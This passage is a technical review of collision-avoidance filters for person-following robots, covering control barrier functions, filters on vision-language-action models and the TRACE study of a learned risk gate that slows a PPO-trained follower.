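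A robot with limited brakes therefore has to allow in advance for the person stopping suddenly. To come to rest 0.8 m from the person, the example robot could travel at no more than 0.92 m/s when it was 1.5 m away. To follow at 1.2 m/s, it would have to stay at least 1.88 m behind. Both figures assume that the person stops instantly and doesn't turn back toward the robot.

With more complicated motion, such a limit is hard to work out by hand. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trained neural networks to estimate it, using the results of calculations that are too slow to run on a moving robot. Some of the networks start from the distance to an obstacle and subtract a correction for the robot's speed and limited control. The correction can't be negative, so a network error can't make the inside of a known obstacle count as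 safe, but it could still make the robot's speed near that obstacle look safer than it is. In tests with ground robots and drones, these methods avoided collisions better than rules based on geometry alone, especially when obstacles moved.

A wall behind the robot can also leave it without a safe command. Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.0 m/s from 1.5 m away, with a wall 0.5 m behind the robot. The same kind of barrier for the wall, again with α = 1, limits the robot's reverse speed to 0.5 m/s at first, and to less as the wall gets nearer. The barrier for the person requires the robot to reverse at 0.3 m/s or more at first, and faster as the person gets nearer. After 0.2 seconds, both limits reach 0.43 m/s, and from then on every command breaks one of the two conditions.

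The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does then. The robot in *Robot Safe Planning In Dynamic Environments Based On Model Predictive Control* (2024), which drives among simulated pedestrians who ignore it, applies its brakes. Braking is a reasonable choice for a wheeled person-following robot. The person may still walk into the robot, but it will probably be standing still.

Errors in the measured distance change the speed limit. If the robot overestimates the distance by 30 cm, the limit with a stationary person rises from 0.7 to 1.0 m/s, and the robot ends up 0.5 m from the person instead of 0.8 m. With EVT-Bench's camera, estimating distance from the person's height in the image never gives less than 1.13 m, so the filter would allow 0.33 m/s until contact.

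The person's speed is even harder to measure. If the robot estimates it from two distance readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, an error of 5 cm in one of them changes the estimate, and therefore the limit, by 0.5 m/s. Averaging over more readings reduces this error but makes the robot slower to detect that the person has stopped.

### A drone that follows another drone

Panja, Hoagg and Baidya (2023), in *Control Barrier Function Based UAV Safety Controller in Autonomous Airborne Tracking*, put a filter of this kind on a drone that followed another drone, which might behave erratically. A simple controller steered the follower straight at the target, and the filter was meant to keep the drones at least 3.0 m apart. The team tested the filter in a flight simulator with a target that flew straight ahead, came back towards the follower or made several turns.

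The drones never collided, but the filter did not always keep them at least 3.0 m apart, as it was set to do. With a target flying straight ahead, the average gap was 2.52 m at α = 0.5, 2.71 m at α = 0.8 and 3.01 m at α = 1, the setting for the main tests. The first two averages are below 3.0 m, so the follower must have spent time inside the limit. When the target made several turns, the two drones twice came extremely close. Panja and colleagues write that safety was never compromised, but the follower violated their own safety condition.

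The filter has two weaknesses that may explain this. Panja and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't account for the limits of the drone's motors. Their published formula also leaves out the target's velocity. In the straight-line case, this reduces the rule to

v_robot ≤ α(d − d_min)

With this rule, a robot 1.5 m behind a person could still drive forward at 0.7 m/s while the person walked towards it at 1.0 m/s. It would back away only once the person was within 0.8 m, and it could match the person's speed only 1 m inside that limit. Because the limit is only 0.8 m from the robot, the person would reach the robot first.

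The effect of α fits this explanation. A larger α normally lets a follower come closer sooner, but here the average gap tended to increase with α. Inside the limit, a larger α has the opposite effect because it requires the follower to retreat faster.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

Recent work has put barrier filters on VLA models, mostly ones that control robot arms. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter called AEGIS to an existing model, π0.5. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and an image of the scene to identify the one object the arm is most likely to hit. A detector finds this object in the image, and depth cameras supply its position. The program then encloses the object in one ellipsoid and the robot's gripper in another, and the filter keeps the two apart.

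They tested the filter on 1,600 simulated episodes in which everyday objects stood near the item to pick up or in the arm's path. When the model controlled only the gripper's position and not its angle, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9% and the success rate from 50.9% to 68.1%. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the item the arm was supposed to pick up.

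The filter did not raise success in every test. When the model also controlled the gripper's angle, success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% without the filter to 46.3% with it. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high above the table. The model then behaved erratically and did not resume the task.

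In *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026) tried to prevent this by correcting the command while the model was still producing it. π0.5 starts with ten random actions and refines them in ten rounds, a method called flow matching. After each round, their program predicts where the ten actions would take the gripper and makes the smallest change that avoids a collision. The model then continues from the corrected actions, so it can adapt the rest of the movement. With this method, 82.8% of episodes had no collision, and the success rate was 81.6%. On the longest tasks, the success rate was 76.8%, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS.

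The comparison favours the newer method, because English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator while Hu and colleagues had to find them with cameras. Even with perfect positions, about one episode in six included a collision, partly because the program protects only the gripper and the rest of the arm can still hit things.

In both studies, the obstacles stood still. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. Its filter updates the position of every object at each step. The table gives the percentages for all three studies, with the results for moving obstacles averaged over four groups of tasks.

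| Filter | Obstacles | No collision | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stationary | 18.7 | 50.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | Stationary | 77.9 | 68.1 |
| English and colleagues | Stationary | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| None | Moving | 23.8 | 69.4 |
| One obstacle, position fixed at the start | Moving | 29.3 | 63.5 |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 73.1 | 69.1 |

An episode can count as a success even if the arm hits something on the way. When obstacles were moving, the model completed the task without a collision in 55.8% of episodes with Park and colleagues' filter, compared with 21.4% without it.

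In the fifth row, a filter that located its obstacle correctly at the start but never updated the position was barely better than no filter. This is the most important result for person following, because a walking person makes an old position useless just as quickly. Updating the position also takes most of the computing time. Hu and colleagues' filter corrects a command in 0.36 ms, but Park and colleagues' complete system takes 49 ms per step, including 19 ms to find the objects in the image.

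A filter would be simpler in some ways on a person-following robot than on an arm. A wheeled base is roughly a circle on the floor, so one barrier can cover all of it, whereas an arm also has an elbow that may hit something. But a model such as TrackVLA outputs waypoints, so the filter would have to come after the controller that turns them into speeds. The model also doesn't output the distance to the person, so the filter would have to get that from a laser scanner or depth camera.

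The higher success rates in the arm experiments may not carry over to person following. A collision ends an EVT-Bench episode in failure, so preventing one gives the robot a chance to succeed. But a filter that makes the robot back away can also make it lose the target. It may also hold the robot close behind a person who has stopped, where the person's head is out of view and the policy has had little training. Hu and colleagues suggest adding training examples from the states that a filter creates. Lee and colleagues' close-range examples for VLX-Go would partly serve this purpose. The arm experiments cannot show whether a filter would raise a person-following robot's success rate, although *TRACE* tested a distance-only filter on a learned follower.

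### Taking the target off the obstacle map

Many robots plan their route on a map that marks the space around every obstacle as blocked, which is a problem when the robot's goal is a person. *The Amazing Race TM* (2020) describes a robot that asks people for directions in a hallway. During the conversation, the person could appear on the map as an obstacle directly in front of the robot, often leaving it no way forward. The robot had to search up to 1.5 m to either side for a starting point to get round them.

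A designer can avoid this by removing the tracked person from the map. The robot can then plan a path towards them, but nothing on the map keeps it from driving into them, so any protection must come from the rest of the system.

Rollo and colleagues protect the target with their 1.25 m stop circle, which works only if the robot recognizes the target. If recognition fails, they expect obstacle avoidance to detect the person. They say both rarely fail at once, and they rely on the three-second limit on old estimates to stop the robot if that happens.

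Cosgun instead sets the goal 0.9 m short of the person and updates it ten times a second. If the goal is on an obstacle, the program moves it back towards the robot until it reaches free space. Because the goal is short of the person, there is less need to remove the person from the map.

Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, offers two methods for following a person. According to Nav2's *Dynamic Object Following*, the first is a dedicated program that keeps the robot at a chosen distance from the person. The example in Nav2's *Configuring Following Server* sets this distance to 1.0 m and allows two seconds without a detection before the robot starts its recovery routine. The second method plans a path to the person and cuts off the last metre.

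Cutting the path short only sets the robot's planned stopping point. In Nav2's example, the robot plans a new path once a second. A person who turned and walked back at 1.4 m/s would cover 1.4 m between plans, more than the metre cut from the path, so another part of the system would have to stop the robot.

Nav2's *Collision Monitor* is a separate program that can correct a learned controller's commands. ROS Index, a catalogue of robot software, describes it as a filter on the speed command. It slows or stops the robot when something enters a set zone. The zone has to be shorter than the following distance, or the robot will keep stopping for its own target. The program takes its data directly from the sensors, bypassing the map and the planner, so it can still detect a person whom the planner has removed. It runs on an ordinary processor, without the strict timing of a certified safety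 device.

Filters for robot arms usually don't treat the target as an obstacle, because the arm has to touch it. Park and colleagues found that one small part of π0.5 reliably shows which object the model is about to reach for. At each step, their filter removes that object from the obstacles, or removes nothing if it can't identify the object. Their collision rate counts only contact with other objects, which is sensible for an arm picking something up.

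On a person-following robot, the same method would remove protection from the person the robot is driving towards. If the policy mistook a stranger for the target, the stranger would lose protection instead. The signal could still be useful for setting a different minimum distance for the target than for bystanders.

In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a human operator controls a humanoid's arms through a headset and chooses which of two neighbouring switches to use. A filter keeps the robot's tool at least 5 cm from the other switch and the walls. If the filter can't find a safe command, the arm stays where it is. In 12 rounds on a real robot, the operator reported success with the chosen switch ten times, and the robot never operated the wrong one.

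In a simulated version, Liu and colleagues allowed contact with only one part of the target and limited the direction of movement at each stage. A person-following robot could similarly let its planner move closer to the target than to other people, but stop it at 0.8 m. The filter in Vu and Liu's companion robot does something similar by keeping the robot outside an ellipse around the user.

Even when the filter accounts for the target, the distance it uses must not depend on recognizing them. Suppose the target has stopped 1.5 m ahead and the tracker switches to a stranger standing 4 m away. A filter that uses the tracker's distance would raise the speed limit from 0.7 to 3.2 m/s, even though the real target is directly in front of the robot. Using the distance to the nearest object in the laser scan would keep the limit at 0.7 m/s. This also protects bystanders, though the robot will slow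 down whenever someone crosses its path.

A designer can remove the tracked person from the planner's map but still include them in the filter. With a following distance of 1.5 m and a minimum distance of 0.8 m, the planner and the filter don't conflict, provided the planner never puts its goal inside the minimum distance.

### What the guarantee assumes

Hu and colleagues prove that their filter will keep the gripper from hitting the obstacle, assuming that the program has identified the right obstacle, located it accurately and enclosed it completely, and that the gripper starts in a safe position. In their main test, 22.1% of episodes still included a collision. They attribute the collisions to errors in finding and measuring the obstacles, which break the proof's assumptions, and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover.

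For a person-following robot, the guarantee assumes that:

- the robot has the correct distance to the person
- the model of how the robot and the person move is accurate
- the robot can always carry out a command that meets the condition

The second assumption is the hardest to meet because the barrier condition uses the person's current speed, which can change within one step. A designer could instead assume that the person is always approaching at a worst-case speed, such as the 1.6 m/s in the industrial separation formula. At 1.5 m from the person, the robot would then have to back away at 0.9 m/s, even if the person were standing still. It could drive forward at 1.2 m/s only when at least 3.6 m away, which is outside TrackVLA's following band. A robot that follows at normal distances therefore has to rely on people not suddenly turning back at full speed.

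Engineers have a better answer to errors in position. Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, use robust barrier functions, which subtract a margin from the limit. In the straight-line case, their condition becomes

v_robot ≤ v_person + α(d_measured − d_min) − γ₁ − γ₂²

Here the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of the margin. The original minimum distance holds if γ₁ is at least as large as the change a measurement error could cause in the command. With α = 1, an error of up to 30 cm can change the speed limit by 0.3 m/s, so γ₁ must be at least 0.3. At a measured distance of 1.5 m from a stationary person, the robot is then limited to just under 0.4 m/s instead of 0.7 m/s.

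If γ₁ is too small, the guarantee weakens but doesn't disappear. With γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.3, an error of 30 cm could bring the robot to within 0.69 m of the person instead of 0.80 m. A designer who can estimate the largest error can calculate the lost distance in advance and raise the minimum distance to compensate.

A large margin makes the robot slow and may leave it with no command that meets the condition. Daş and colleagues therefore adjust the margin as the robot drives. Their program samples possible positions around the estimated one, checks how much the command would change, and chooses γ₁ and γ₂ accordingly. In trials on a tracked robot that steered around obstacles, this method worked better overall than earlier versions. The samples may miss the worst case, so the adjustment only approximates what the proof requires.

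The method also needs an upper limit on the error in the measured distance. Such a limit is realistic for a depth camera or laser scanner that is usually accurate to a few centimetres, but much less useful when the tracker confuses two people. In the earlier example, switching to a stranger added 2.5 m to the measured distance. If the filter always allowed for an error that large, a robot 1.5 m behind a stationary target would have to back away at 1.8 m/s, even while tracking the right person.

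## A learned gate that slows the robot when the target is in doubt

A barrier filter protects people only if it has an accurate measure of their distance, and it can do little when the tracker confuses one person with another. *TRACE*, a study from October 2026, tried a different kind of filter, a small network that estimates collision risk, partly from signs that the target is hard to tell apart from other people, and briefly slows the robot when the risk is high. The team developed it because training with PPO had made their robot better at following people but also more likely to hit them.

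### Better following, more collisions

The follower is a VLA model with 0.6 billion parameters. Most of the model recognizes the target, and a final part called the planner head turns the result into eight waypoints. The robot executes the first one, takes a new image and plans again, ten times a second. The team first trained the model by imitation on about 1.4 million examples. They then trained only the planner head with PPO for 200 simulated episodes, which took about two hours on one graphics card.

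The reward at each step was

r = F − 5C + 0.5(d_before − d_now) − 0.3L

F is 1 when the robot is in the following band, C is 1 when it collides, and L is 1 when the target is more than 4 m away. Each is 0 otherwise. The third term rewards the robot for reducing its distance to the target, measured in metres.

The team ran the PPO training five times. The table shows EVT-Bench results, in percent, for the original model and for the average of the five trained policies.

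| Setting | Success | Following | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single target | 78.26 → 86.45 | 75.70 → 80.88 | 4.13 → 4.09 |
| Distractors | 41.38 → 43.99 | 54.46 → 55.44 | 11.01 → 13.78 |
| Ambiguous | 59.13 → 63.67 | 69.82 → 72.48 | 7.39 → 8.74 |

With distractors, all five policies collided more often than the original model, by an average of about 38 collisions in 1,380 episodes. Collisions also rose in the ambiguous setting, but the increase was within the variation between repeated tests of a single policy. With only one person in the scene, success rose the most and collisions stayed the same, so persistence seems dangerous mainly when other people are around.

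The reward favors taking risks. Episodes last at most 300 steps in the version of the benchmark that Zlotnikov and colleagues used, so a robot can earn up to 300 points for following, while a collision subtracts only 5. Suppose the robot can either hold back and lose the target, earning nothing more, or keep going. If it keeps going and avoids a collision, it follows for another 50 steps, or five seconds. By the rule used earlier for Vu and Liu's reward, keeping going has the higher expected reward if the chance of a collision is below 50/(50 + 5), or 91%, ignoring the smaller terms and the discount factor.

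### Why persistence can end in contact

For one of the five policies, the team compared how each episode ended before and after PPO. "Normal" means the episode ended without a collision or target loss, but not necessarily in success.

| Ending before PPO | Normal after PPO | Target lost after PPO | Collision after PPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 642 | 74 | 69 | 785 |
| Target lost | 109 | 307 | 30 | 446 |
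| Collision | 33 | 15 | 101 | 149 |
| Total | 784 | 396 | 200 | 1,380 |

With PPO, target losses fell by 50 and collisions rose by a net 51, but most of the new collisions did not replace target losses. Of the 99 episodes that newly ended in collision, 69 had ended normally without PPO and 30 had ended in target loss.

Many of these changes are also due to chance. The ending changed in 330 episodes, or 24%, and testing the same policy twice changes 22 to 25% of endings. The individual cells are therefore weak evidence of what PPO did to a particular episode. The totals are more reliable, because repeated tests of an unchanged policy differed by at most 19 collisions.

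The team attributes this to the policy following for longer on the same estimates of who and where the target is. PPO could not improve these estimates because it didn't change the part of the model that produces them. If a distractor crosses in front of the target, the model may become less certain which person to follow. If the robot then slows down, it may lose the target but is unlikely to hit them. If it keeps driving towards its best guess, it stays with the target when the guess is right, but the target may be directly in its way if the guess is wrong or the target has stopped behind the distractor.

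Extra time near people probably explains part of the increase in collisions. In the run shown in the table, there were 65 fewer failures in which the robot had been following but then fell too far behind, and 47 more collisions while following. The extra time can't be the whole explanation, though, because the following rate rose by less than 2% of its original value while collisions rose by a quarter. Either the added time was unusually dangerous, or the policy also took more risks during the rest of the walk.

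The planner head may, for example, have learned to follow more closely. The reward function gives points for reducing the distance even when the robot is already too close, so moving from 1.2 m to 0.7 m still earns 0.25. Freezing recognition shows that the planner head caused the extra collisions, but not whether it did so by following the person for longer or more closely.

Better following does not always bring more collisions. When Lee and colleagues trained VLX-Go on corrections from its oracle, it succeeded more often with distractors present and collided less.

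### From risk score to slower driving

The gate sits between the policy and the motors. At every step, it combines 84 numbers into a risk score from 0 to 1:

| Inputs | How many |
|---|---|
| Output of a learned probe that matches people in the image to the instruction, including rough direction and distance, confidence and time since the last match | 33 |
| Boxes around the people in view and how clearly the target's box stands out from the next best match | 16 |
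| The planner's proposed path | 15 |
| The previous, proposed and last executed commands | 9 |
| Size and position of the target's box in the image | 6 |
| The robot's velocity | 3 |
| Number of people in view and number of steps so far | 2 |

The network that calculates the score has only 28,000 parameters and takes about 0.15 milliseconds to run on one processor core. The team trained it on about 113,000 moments from earlier tests, some of which ended in collisions.

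The paper's main text says that only the steps shortly before a collision were labeled dangerous, but an appendix says that every recorded step of an episode that ended in a collision was. With the second method, the network would learn to recognize episodes that tend to end in a collision, which isn't quite the same as recognizing that one is about to happen.

When the score reaches 0.868, the gate cuts forward speed to 25% and sideways speed to 60% of what the policy proposed. It doesn't change turning, so the robot keeps facing the person. It doesn't slow reversing either, because slowing a retreat wouldn't make contact less likely. Below that score, the policy's command goes through unchanged.

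After the team recalibrated the score, which is not itself a probability, a score of 0.868 corresponded to a risk of about 11%. Many of the slowdowns are therefore probably unnecessary, but each one is brief and does little harm.

With distractors, the gate acted on 1.6% of steps, spread over 31% of episodes. The robot was typically 0.86 m from the person on those steps, compared with 1.54 m the rest of the time. On about a third of those steps, the robot wasn't driving forward, so the gate could change only its sideways speed.

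In one episode the team chose as an illustration, the robot without the gate hit the person after 25 steps. With the gate, it followed for all 300 steps and never came closer than 0.68 m. The gate acted on 52 of those steps, far more than usual.

### Fewer collisions in repeated tests

Across the five policies, the gate reduced collisions with distractors from 13.78% to 9.83%. It raised the success rate from 43.99% to 46.02% and the following rate from 55.44% to 57.58%. All three measures improved for every policy.

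On average, each policy had about 55 fewer collisions. Normal endings increased by 41 and target losses by 13, so most of the prevented collisions did not become target losses. Preventing a collision lets the episode continue, which helps explain why slowing down raised the success rate.

An improvement of four points could be partly luck, because the benchmark gives different results each time. Small numerical differences in the graphics card's calculations slightly change the robot's commands, and the episodes then diverge. Results also drifted as the team changed their software. One PPO policy had a collision rate of 12.75% in April and 14.06% in a later test.

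The team ran the gated and ungated policies at the same time on the same machines, mixing their episodes. They also ran pairs of identical policies to measure how large a difference chance would produce. Collisions fell by 3.77 points with the gate (95% confidence interval 2.90 to 4.67), compared with an average difference of 0.29 points in the identical pairs. This is good evidence that the gate reduced collisions in the simulator.

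But the gate mostly repaired damage that PPO had done. The original model collided in 11.01% of episodes, only 1.18 points more than the gated policy, and repeated tests of one policy can differ by more than that. The clearest benefit over the original model is a success rate nearly five points higher, with no increase in collisions.

The gated robot still collided with its target in about 10% of episodes and succeeded in fewer than half. By comparison, TrackWAM succeeded in 84% of distractor episodes and collided in about 5%. Nobody has tested whether the gate would help a follower as good as TrackWAM.

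### Slowing at other times

The gate might work only because it makes the robot slower. To test this, the team slowed the robot at other times. They also tried other ways to train the policy. The table gives the results that were averaged over five policies, as percentages. The last three rows come from a later round of tests with its own PPO baseline.

| Method | Success | Following | Collisions |
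|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 43.99 | 55.44 | 13.78 |
| PPO with the gate | 46.02 | 57.58 | 9.83 |
| Slight slowing at every step | 43.39 | 55.14 | 13.67 |
| Slowing at random steps | 43.96 | 55.47 | 13.67 |
| Slowing 37 steps late | 43.65 | 55.57 | 14.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, fast adjustment | 12.70 | 32.20 | 28.67 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, slow adjustment | 12.28 | 31.37 | 26.61 |
| PPO alone, later tests | 43.48 | 55.24 | 13.59 |
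| Proximity rule | 43.65 | 55.51 | 12.91 |
| Full slowing at every step | 6.54 | 24.25 | 6.01 |

Slowing the robot at random steps is the most useful comparison because it cut speed by the same amounts and about as often as the gate did. Random slowing made no difference, so the timing of the slowdowns matters.

The other two comparisons in this group are weaker. Slight slowing spread the gate's total speed reduction over the whole walk, so the robot was only about 1% slower at each step, which is unlikely to have prevented many collisions. The late version used a risk score that was 3.7 seconds old and acted only half as often as the gate. In many episodes, the collision would have happened before the warning took effect.

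Slowing the robot to the gate's reduced speeds at every step, a quarter of its intended speed, cut collisions to 6.01% of episodes, but the robot could not keep up and success fell to 6.54%. Some of the remaining collisions may have happened because the person walked into the robot, which no rule about its forward speed can prevent.

The proximity rule slowed the robot when the probe placed the target in its nearest distance category with enough confidence. It acted as often as the gate and reduced speed by the same amount. Collisions fell by 0.68 points, which could be due to chance, so such a rule may have a small effect or none.

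### Changing the reward or the training

The remaining comparisons use only one policy each, so they are less certain. The table shows the result without each change and then with it.

| Change | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much PPO training | 41.88 → 46.09 | 14.06 → 16.30 |
| Collision penalty raised from 5 to 10 | 41.88 → 41.88 | 14.06 → 21.01 |
| Learned filter using only distance | 44.57 → 43.84 | 12.75 → 13.55 |

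More PPO training raised both success and collisions, which fits the earlier pattern, but the increase in collisions is not much larger than the differences between repeated tests.

Doubling the penalty was followed by a much larger increase, of about 96 collisions. This doesn't show that a higher penalty makes robots more dangerous, because the team also lowered the learning rate and trained for 600 episodes instead of 200, and the longer training could have caused the increase. Still, a penalty of 10 was unlikely to help much. In the earlier example, it lowers the collision risk at which the robot no longer gains by continuing from 91% to 83%. In the crowd-following study by Gong and colleagues, doubling the weight for human safety left collisions almost unchanged.

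PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the collision penalty during training to limit collisions to 10% of episodes, gave every policy a lower success rate than plain PPO. For one policy, the penalty's multiplier started at 5, rose to 13.8 after the first round of training, then fell by 2 after each of the next three. Under the team's update rule, these changes imply that 54% of episodes in the first round ended in a collision and none did in the next three. The robot avoided collisions in those three rounds by no longer following anyone. In the final test, without the random variation that PPO adds during training, it still collided in 26% of episodes.

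The same method produced a usable follower for crowds in Gong and colleagues' study, so these results don't show that it is unsuitable for person following. *TRACE* trained it for only 200 episodes in four rounds, adjusting the multiplier once after each, and tried two adjustment speeds. Gong and colleagues also limited how close the robot came to people, which gives training useful information long before a collision.

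The learned distance-only filter didn't reduce collisions, and the team concludes that distance is necessary but not sufficient for judging risk. In a separate test on recorded data, a risk network with only distance inputs was also the least accurate at ranking dangerous moments. Information about commands and the target's identity helped most. The filter's result is weak evidence, however, because it comes from one policy and the 0.8-point difference could be due to chance.

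The team tried several other methods, which worked less well. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that lacks PPO's estimate of future reward, finished training with 1% success and 52% collisions. A learned correction meant to bring the robot back to its target had collision rates similar to the gate's, but it succeeded less often and its results varied more between policies.

### The effect disappears with a learned detector

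In the main tests, the simulator gave the gate exact boxes around the people in the camera image and indicated which person was the target, so the gate did not have to find the target itself. The policy that drove the robot did not receive this information.

This also changes what the gate's identity measure means. The program calculated how much each box overlapped the target's true box, then compared the two highest overlaps. The best match is normally the target itself, so a small difference mainly shows that someone else appears in almost the same part of the image. That is a useful warning of a crowded view, but it doesn't measure a camera-based tracker's uncertainty about which person is the target. The probe's own confidence is closer to a measure of that uncertainty.

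The researchers then replaced the simulator's boxes with those from RT-DETR, an existing neural network that detects people in ordinary images. The probe identified the target by comparing each person with the instruction. The team retrained the risk network on this information and set a new threshold of 0.798 so that it would act about as often as before.

The gate had no detectable effect when the team tested gated and ungated policies at the same time. Collisions fell by 0.22 points, less than the 0.29-point difference between identical policies, and success fell by 0.54 points. In an earlier comparison, collisions had fallen by 1.09 points over five policies, and a standard statistical test suggested that chance was an unlikely explanation. But the team had tested all the ungated policies before the gated ones, so drift in the benchmark could have produced that result.

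The gate still acted on 2.1% of steps and in 45% of episodes, more often than the original, but evidently not at the right moments. The poor timing may be partly because the probe needs at least two people to compare, and the new detector more often found only one. This left the probe without a result on 45% of steps, up from 32%.

Tests on recorded data showed little sign of this. A common measure of how well a score separates dangerous moments from safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.713 to 0.690. A designer relying on that figure could have expected the gate to keep most of its benefit.

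The paper's main text still describes the effect with a learned detector as about one point, but the later test in the appendix is the better evidence. A real robot would have to use a learned detector.

### Other settings and thresholds

For the ambiguous setting, the team trained a separate risk network and used gentler slowing. Collisions again appeared to fall at first, from 8.74% to 8.14%, but the difference shrank to 0.06 percentage points when the team tested both versions at the same time. There is therefore no good evidence that the gate helps in this setting.

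With a single target, the gate never activated. The complete system's published results in that setting are slightly better than those for PPO alone, but the improvement came from another round of PPO training and from choosing between two versions of each policy.

Even with distractors, the result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 44.44 | 12.52 |
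| 0.85 | 44.12 | 12.97 |
| 0.868 | 46.02 | 9.83 |
| 0.88 | 44.41 | 12.09 |
| 0.90 | 44.16 | 12.45 |

These figures are averages over five policies. The 0.85 threshold worked much worse than 0.868, which is hard to explain because a gate with the lower threshold acts in all the same situations and a few more. The team chose 0.868 before the full tests and saw its benefit again when they repeated them, so luck in choosing the best of five results doesn't fully explain the difference.

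A software fault might explain the results for the neighbouring thresholds. In May, the team changed a program that prepares some of the gate's inputs. With the altered inputs, the gate acted on only 0.18% of steps and collisions fell by about one point, which is similar to those results. If the team tested the neighbouring thresholds after the change, the gate would hardly have acted. The published trigger rates for each threshold come from an earlier recording, so they can't show whether this happened. Either way, a designer couldn't safely assume that a threshold chosen in one building would work in another.

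The team had also trained the risk network on recordings of the same 1,380 episodes it used for the main tests, though other policies were driving in most of those recordings. In the 281 episodes whose recordings were kept out of training, collisions fell by 4.13 points, which suggests that the network had not merely memorized dangerous routes. The success rate in these episodes hardly changed, but the sample is too small to rule out an improvement.

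The effect was smaller when the simulator used a different shape to calculate collisions. With three alternative shapes, collisions fell by 0.72 to 2.15 points instead of 3.96. The 0.72-point reduction comes from a single policy and could be due to chance.

The team ran no trials on a real robot. They measured how fast the risk network runs, but not the delay of the complete system, which would also have to detect people and compare them with the instruction. They also did not check whether the system identifies people of different appearance equally well. If it doesn't, the gate could protect some people less than others.

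The gate doesn't guarantee safety, because if the risk network misses a dangerous moment, the policy's command goes to the motors unchanged, with no sign that anything is wrong. Even when the gate acts, it can only reduce the speed the policy has chosen, and can't stop the robot or make it back away.

### What a barrier filter might have done

The proximity rule in the study used the probe's rough distance categories and could only slow the robot, and the distance-only filter was another learned model. None of the alternatives was a barrier filter that used an accurate distance and could stop or reverse the robot, so their poor results don't show that a hard limit on distance would fail.

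The gate and a barrier filter would act differently in the situations where the gate typically intervenes. Suppose the robot is 0.86 m behind a person who has stopped, and the policy proposes 0.8 m/s. The gate reduces this to 0.2 m/s. At that speed, the robot would come within 0.5 m of the person, which counts as a collision, after 1.8 seconds. A barrier filter with a minimum distance of 0.8 m and α = 1 would limit the robot to 0.06 m/s. If the person stepped back toward the robot at 0.5 m/s, the filter would make the robot reverse at 0.44 m/s.

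In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a filter closer to this on robots driving to a fixed destination while one person walked around. The filter took the positions of people and objects from the simulator and could change both the robot's acceleration and its turning rate. It accounted for the person only if they had recently been in the camera's view, and left extra room in case they changed speed or direction.

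They also trained a neural network to imitate this filter using only camera images and the robot's speed. The table gives the average results, in percent, for three navigation policies in three places. Each figure covers 900 simulated trials.

| Filter | Reached the destination | Hit the person | Hit something else | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 4.1 |
| Positions from the simulator | 76.8 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 14.7 |
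| Camera images | 74.0 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 12.1 |

The filter cut collisions with the person by two-thirds when it used positions from the simulator. When Yoo and colleagues removed the extra room for changes in the person's movement, these collisions rose from 7.3% to 12.1%.

The camera version kept most of the benefit, unlike the gate when it lost the simulator's boxes. A real wheeled robot hit a person 29 times in 90 runs without the filter and 10 times in 90 runs with it, and the number of successful runs rose from 37 to 62. However, the team trained a separate network for each place, using a detailed simulation of it, so these results don't show how well the filter would work somewhere new.

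The filter also made the robot run out of time more often, in 14.7% of simulated trials instead of 4.1% when it used the simulator's positions. The same delays could make a person-following robot lose its target.

The missing experiment would add a barrier filter with accurate distances to the PPO follower from *TRACE*, compare it with the learned gate, and count both target losses and collisions. The versions would have to run at the same time, since a single test of each on EVT-Bench can't reliably detect a one-point difference. Repeating the experiment with distances from a camera or laser scanner would show whether the filter still works without distances supplied by the simulator.
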